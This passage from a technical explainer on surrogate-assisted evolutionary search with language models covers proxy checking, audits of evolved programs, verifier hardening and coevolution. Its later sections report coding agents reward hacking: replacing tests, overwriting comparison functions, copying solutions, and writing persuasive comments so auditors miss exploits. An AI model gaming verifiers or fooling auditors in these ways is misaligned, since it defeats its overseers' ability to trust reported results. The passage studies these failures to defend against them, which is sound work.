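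If the search checks only a few candidates, an unchecked copy of an exploit can still become a parent. Suppose two copies both have a proxy score of 95 and a true quality of 30. If the search checks one of them, that copy drops to 30, but the other keeps its 95 and is selected. This may help explain why the search needs so many checks. Jin and Branke report experiments in which the search converged correctly every time only when more than half of all evaluations used the true function. In other experiments, 30% was enough in most cases when the search grouped similar candidates and checked one from each group. These figures come from particular test problems, but they are far above the share that most searches with language models could check. Checking half of 800 candidates would take 400 human judgments.

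How often to check also depends on the surrogate's accuracy, which changes during the search. Jin warns that checking at fixed intervals can make the search swing back and forth when the surrogate's errors are large. An alternative from classical optimization is to compare the improvement the surrogate predicted with the true improvement. If the surrogate predicted a gain of 10 points and the true gain was 9, the search can go longer before the next check, but if the true gain was 2, the next check should come sooner.

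Altarabichi, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2021), in *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Algorithm for Wrapper Feature Selection*, used a genetic algorithm to choose which input variables a classifier should use. Their surrogate was the same classifier trained on a small part of the data. At regular intervals, the algorithm retested the best candidate with the full data. If its true score had stopped improving, the algorithm switched to a surrogate trained on more data, and it used the full data for the final stage. On average, it reached near-optimal solutions three times faster than an ordinary genetic algorithm.

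Evolution control also works when the surrogate is a neural network. *A Surrogate-Assisted Controller for Expensive Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a network to predict how much reward a simulated robot would collect. When the network scored a whole generation, the algorithm kept a protected copy of the best controller from the last real test, so a wrong prediction couldn't displace it. A search with a language model could similarly keep its best checked answer separate from the candidates with the highest proxy scores.

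### How accurate the surrogate has to be

Hanawa, Harada and Miura (2025), in *Impact of Surrogate Model Accuracy on Performance and Model Management Strategy*, varied a surrogate's accuracy directly. Their artificial surrogate looked up which of two candidates was truly better and gave the wrong answer with a fixed probability. They tested accuracies from 0.5, which is random guessing, to 1.0 on six standard problems. Each search could use 2,000 true evaluations, and surrogate evaluations did not count toward that limit.

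They compared three strategies. In *pre-selection*, the surrogate predicts whether a child is better than its parent, and only the promising children get a true evaluation. The individual-based strategy checked the 20 best-ranked candidates in each generation. The generation-based one ran for 30 generations on the surrogate alone and then checked a single candidate. Their recommendations were:

| Surrogate accuracy | Recommended strategy |
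|---|---|
| 0.50–0.56 | Individual-based |
| 0.57–0.99 | Generation-based |
| 1.00 | Pre-selection |

A surrogate that is right only 57% of the time can, surprisingly, run unsupervised for 30 generations, partly because of the budget. On the larger problems, which used 150 evaluations for the starting population, the generation-based strategy could run for about 55,000 generations and the individual-based one for about 92. Such a large difference is possible only if generating new candidates takes almost no compute, but with a language model this step often takes more compute than any other.

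The other reason is that the errors were drawn at random for each comparison, so they tended to cancel out. A reward model that is right 57% of the time because it always scores longer answers higher would push all 30 generations in the same direction. Hanawa and colleagues also kept accuracy the same everywhere, whereas a real reward model may be least accurate on the unusual answers that a search finds. A worse surrogate plausibly needs more frequent checks, but the thresholds don't carry over to reward models.

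Pre-selection is more robust to a poor surrogate, an advantage the table doesn't show. When the surrogate's predictions were no better than chance, pre-selection did about as well as a search without a surrogate, while the generation-based strategy usually did worse. Under pre-selection, a child replaces its parent only if it scores better on the true function. A poor surrogate can therefore make the search discard good candidates, but not accept worse ones. The same holds for any search that uses a reward model to discard answers and an exact check to accept them.

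### Spending fifty true evaluations

Suppose a search has produced 10,000 answers and an expert can judge 50 of them. The reward model gives its highest scores to 100 answers that exploit it, and it underrates 400 excellent ones.

If the expert judges the 50 top-scoring answers, they will all be found to be exploits. This proves that the reward model is wrong where its accuracy matters most, and it provides 50 examples for retraining. But it doesn't show how common exploits are, and it yields no good answers. Judging the next 50 wouldn't yield any either, because they are exploits too.

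A random sample of 50 has a 60% chance of containing no exploits, so the reward model could look fine. But the sample does give a fair estimate of the reward model's overall accuracy, and it has an 87% chance of including at least one of the underrated answers, which never appear among the top scorers.

In the experiments that Jin and Branke describe, checking the best-ranked candidates worked better than checking random ones. That makes sense if the aim is to guide the search correctly, since the top scorers become parents. Another option is to check the candidates with the most uncertain surrogate scores, which are often in unexplored regions. Combining a high score with high uncertainty did better than using either alone. In the example, grouping similar answers first would also help. If the exploits resemble one another, judging one or two from their group would expose them and leave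 most of the 50 evaluations for other answers.

In an evolutionary search, five checks in each of ten generations take as much work as 50 at the end, but they can reveal an exploit while it still has only a few descendants.

### What can serve as the true function

Jin ranks methods of evaluating engineering designs by accuracy. For a turbine blade, a wind tunnel test is the most accurate, followed by a full simulation, a simplified simulation, and a fitted curve. The "true" function in one project is often the approximation in another. Methods of evaluating language model outputs can be ranked in a similar way, and the most accurate method differs from task to task.

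*Proof checking* is the most reliable method. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so the remaining risk is mostly that the formal statement doesn't express what the user meant. *Execution* shows what a program does on particular inputs, but a check that doesn't cover all the requirements can miss violations, as the audit of the transaction-scheduling programs showed. *Human judgment* can cover requirements that nobody wrote down, but it is slow, and people make systematic errors.

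*Hidden tests* are tasks that the search never uses for selection. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models improve an agent's harness, the program that gives a model its tools and organizes its work. Each search could measure its progress on 160 visible tasks, and 448 hidden ones determined the final score. For the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest visible score so far averaged 50.1 over the search, while the final harness scored 46.3 on the hidden tasks. Part of this gap probably comes from selecting repeatedly on the same visible tasks. Huang and colleagues also found that models often made good changes early and harmful ones later. Hidden tests can expose both problems, but they no longer count as hidden once a designer uses their results to choose between searches.

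### When no true score is available

Sometimes the search has to finish before anyone can check a candidate. Testing a new protein in a laboratory might take months, for example, so the search can use only a fixed set of earlier measurements. Researchers call this *offline* optimization, and their main precaution is to keep the search near designs whose true scores they know.

How a search should use the surrogate's uncertainty depends on whether it can check its candidates. Suppose the surrogate predicts 90 ± 10 for one design and 85 ± 2 for another. If the search can check them, it has reason to try the first, because the score could be as high as 100 and the measurement will improve the surrogate either way. If it can't, it should prefer the second, which will probably score at least 83, whereas the first could score as low as 80.

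A *conservative* surrogate includes this caution in its training. In a well-known version from 2021, conservative objective models, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues train the surrogate to minimize

prediction error + α × (average predicted score of designs found by searching the surrogate − average predicted score of measured designs)

During training, an optimizer repeatedly searches for designs that the current surrogate scores highly. The second part of the formula lowers those predictions unless the measurements support them. A false optimum far from the data therefore tends to shrink before the real search begins. A larger α makes the surrogate more conservative.

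However, the surrogate underrates new designs that are truly better, and the right α can't be found directly without new measurements. Staying near known data also doesn't protect against exploits already in the measurements. If human raters consistently preferred confident wrong answers, the known data would include high scores for those answers.

### Auditing evolved programs

In program evolution, a common second measurement is an audit of the code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) presents Vesper, a system in which coding agents evolve programs. After a program is scored, a separate agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper bars suspected exploits from becoming parents.

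The test of Vesper involved packing 26 circles into a square, where the score is the sum of the radii. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini did all the auditing. It flagged 8% to 17% of the programs written by the stronger GPT-5.2-Codex, depending on the set-up, and none of its own. The table shows the best score from two runs in each set-up. In half of the set-ups, the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts.

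| Model writing the programs | Database | With audit | Without audit, impossible scores removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

These results don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' conclusion that the audit helped the stronger model. Without the audit, the highest raw score was over 10 billion, but no valid packing can score above about 2.88 because the circles' total area can't exceed the square's. After the researchers removed all scores above 3, the searches without an audit had done at least as well as those with one. The audit also used tokens that could have been used to generate more programs.

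A simple limit on the score was therefore enough for this problem, but it wouldn't catch an exploit with a believable score, such as the schedule that left out 45 of 300 transactions. An audit is more useful for such exploits, but this experiment doesn't show how many it would catch.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, compared audits with hidden tests. They gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems in a folder that also contained the test cases and the testing script, which made cheating easy. They withheld up to ten tests per problem and had language models judge the solutions. People then reviewed every solution flagged by any of these methods.

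The hidden tests added little. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, seven of Claude Code's improper solutions passed all the visible tests. One was an outright hack, and six used shortcuts that don't work in general. The hidden tests caught the hack and three of the shortcuts, but they also failed two legitimate attempts. They probably missed the other three shortcuts because they came from the same collection as the visible tests and shared its gaps. Smith and colleagues used a better design in their study of program repair, with a second set of tests written independently of the first.

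The model judges did well on the clear problems, and two of them made no errors. But there were only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, and a judge that misses a fifth of cases would still have a 7% chance of catching all 12. On nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers, agents cheated far more often and the judges made more mistakes. The agents also weren't part of a search that selected for cheating solutions the judge had missed.

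### Repairing the verifier

An audit removes individual exploits but leaves the fault in place. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, describe a method for repairing the verifier automatically. It first moves the verifier into a separate environment, where the agent can't tamper with it, and copies over only the files that the task asks for. Then it repeats these steps:

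1. A *hacker*, a language model that can read the verifier's code, tries to get full marks without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a *fixer* studies the attack and changes the verifier or the list of files that reach it.
3. The system rejects the change if it weakens existing checks, if known honest solutions no longer pass, or if a fresh agent can no longer solve the task.

A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made the repairs for 102 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal Bench. Stronger models then attacked the repaired verifiers. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts by Claude Opus 5:

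| Verifier | Honest attempts | Attacks without help | Attacks using published exploits | Attacks after reading the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Moved to a separate environment | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| After up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| Same, without step 3 | 71.2 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 57.5 |

The last row shows why step 3 is necessary. Without it, the verifier became slightly harder to attack but also rejected many honest solutions. An evolutionary search would lose those solutions as parents.

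Repeated rounds mattered because each repair tended to leave the verifier open to another attack. In one task, the hacker first replaced the tests with its own. After the fixer blocked that, the hacker disabled a function that the tests used to compare results, and when the fixer wrote a new comparison function, the hacker overwrote it. Collecting attacks on the first version and repairing it once worked less well. Attackers who had read the code of a verifier repaired this way still succeeded in 72.5% to 83.3% of attempts.

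These are large improvements, but each attacker had only three attempts per task, and an evolutionary search with hundreds of candidates is far more likely to find a rare exploit. Such a search may have no access to the verifier's code, but every score provides some information about the verifier. Its chances of success probably fall between those of attackers who had read the code and those who hadn't.

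### The auditor as a second target

Once an auditor's verdict determines which candidates can become parents, that verdict is part of the proxy score. The search then favours candidates that pass both the verifier and the auditor. If 1% of 800 candidates are exploits and the auditor has a 10% chance of missing each one, there is a 57% chance that at least one exploit passes.

If the auditor missed an exploit by chance, it will probably catch most of the exploit's children, and the lineage will die out. But if the auditor consistently misses that kind of exploit, the children will pass as well. The auditor's success rate on new exploits is therefore a poor predictor of its success rate later in the search. In the experiments by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, some chains of models wrote increasingly persuasive comments to justify their exploits. Removing comments before an audit is an easy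 precaution against this.

Keeping one check outside the search loop also helps. A designer might use a cheaper auditor to filter parents during the search and save expert review for the final candidates, so that the search can't adapt to the expert's errors. This protection weakens if the designer reruns the search until a result passes, because the expert's verdict then becomes part of the selection.

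### Verifiers that change with the search

The hacker and fixer resemble *competitive coevolution*, in which two populations evolve against each other and each determines the other's fitness. In a classic 1990 example, W. Daniel Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. A second population consisted of test lists, which gained fitness when the networks failed to sort them. The best network for 16 numbers needed 61 comparisons when the tests evolved too, compared with 65 when they didn't. The best known network used 60.

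One way coevolution can fail is *cycling*, in which each new version beats its latest opponent but nothing improves overall. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers, so its developers retrain it on the latest exploits. It now penalizes length but overrates flattery. After another round of retraining, it penalizes flattery but no longer penalizes length, so long answers score well again.

In the second, *disengagement*, one side becomes so strong that the other gets no useful feedback, as when every program fails every test. This can also be mistaken for success. For example, Zeng and colleagues' method can stop once the hacker finds no more exploits within its budget, but the hacker might just be too weak to find those that remain.

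The usual remedy for cycling is an archive of past opponents, often called a *hall of fame*. Each new verifier has to handle a sample of old exploits as well as current ones. Zeng and colleagues' rule against weakening existing checks serves a similar purpose. An archive stops old exploits from returning but doesn't prevent new ones. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly retrained their digit classifier on fooling images, evolution kept finding new ones.

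Coevolution also needs some measure of true quality to tell whether a high-scoring candidate is an exploit or a real solution. Bhattacharya (2013), in *Evolutionary Approaches to Expensive Optimisation*, mentions a method by Schmidt and Lipson that evolves low-compute fitness predictors alongside the solutions. It rewards a predictor for agreeing with the true fitness function on a few measured candidates. The predictors can change during the search, but these measurements keep them from drifting away from true fitness.

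*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) argues that no fixed reward function can stay effective as models improve, so verifiers have to keep improving with them. It argues that verifiers should be scalable, faithful to what the user wants, and hard to exploit, and that most existing methods manage only two of the three. Tests scale well and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what the user wants. Model judges also scale well and cover more, but they are easier to exploit. Expert review is too expensive to use widely.

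The team's evidence comes from training, which changes the model itself. The team added a judge to filter out badly specified tasks and a monitor to track how agents reached their solutions. Across three sets of software tasks, the share that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The monitor was important because a final program can look correct even if the agent copied it from the internet.

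The claim about fixed reward functions is too broad, however. The Qwen Team supports it with Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it behaves as required. But a verifier doesn't have to decide every case, because it can require a formal proof with each program and reject any program without one. A sound proof checker remains reliable however capable the model becomes, although someone still has to check that the formal requirements match what the user wants.
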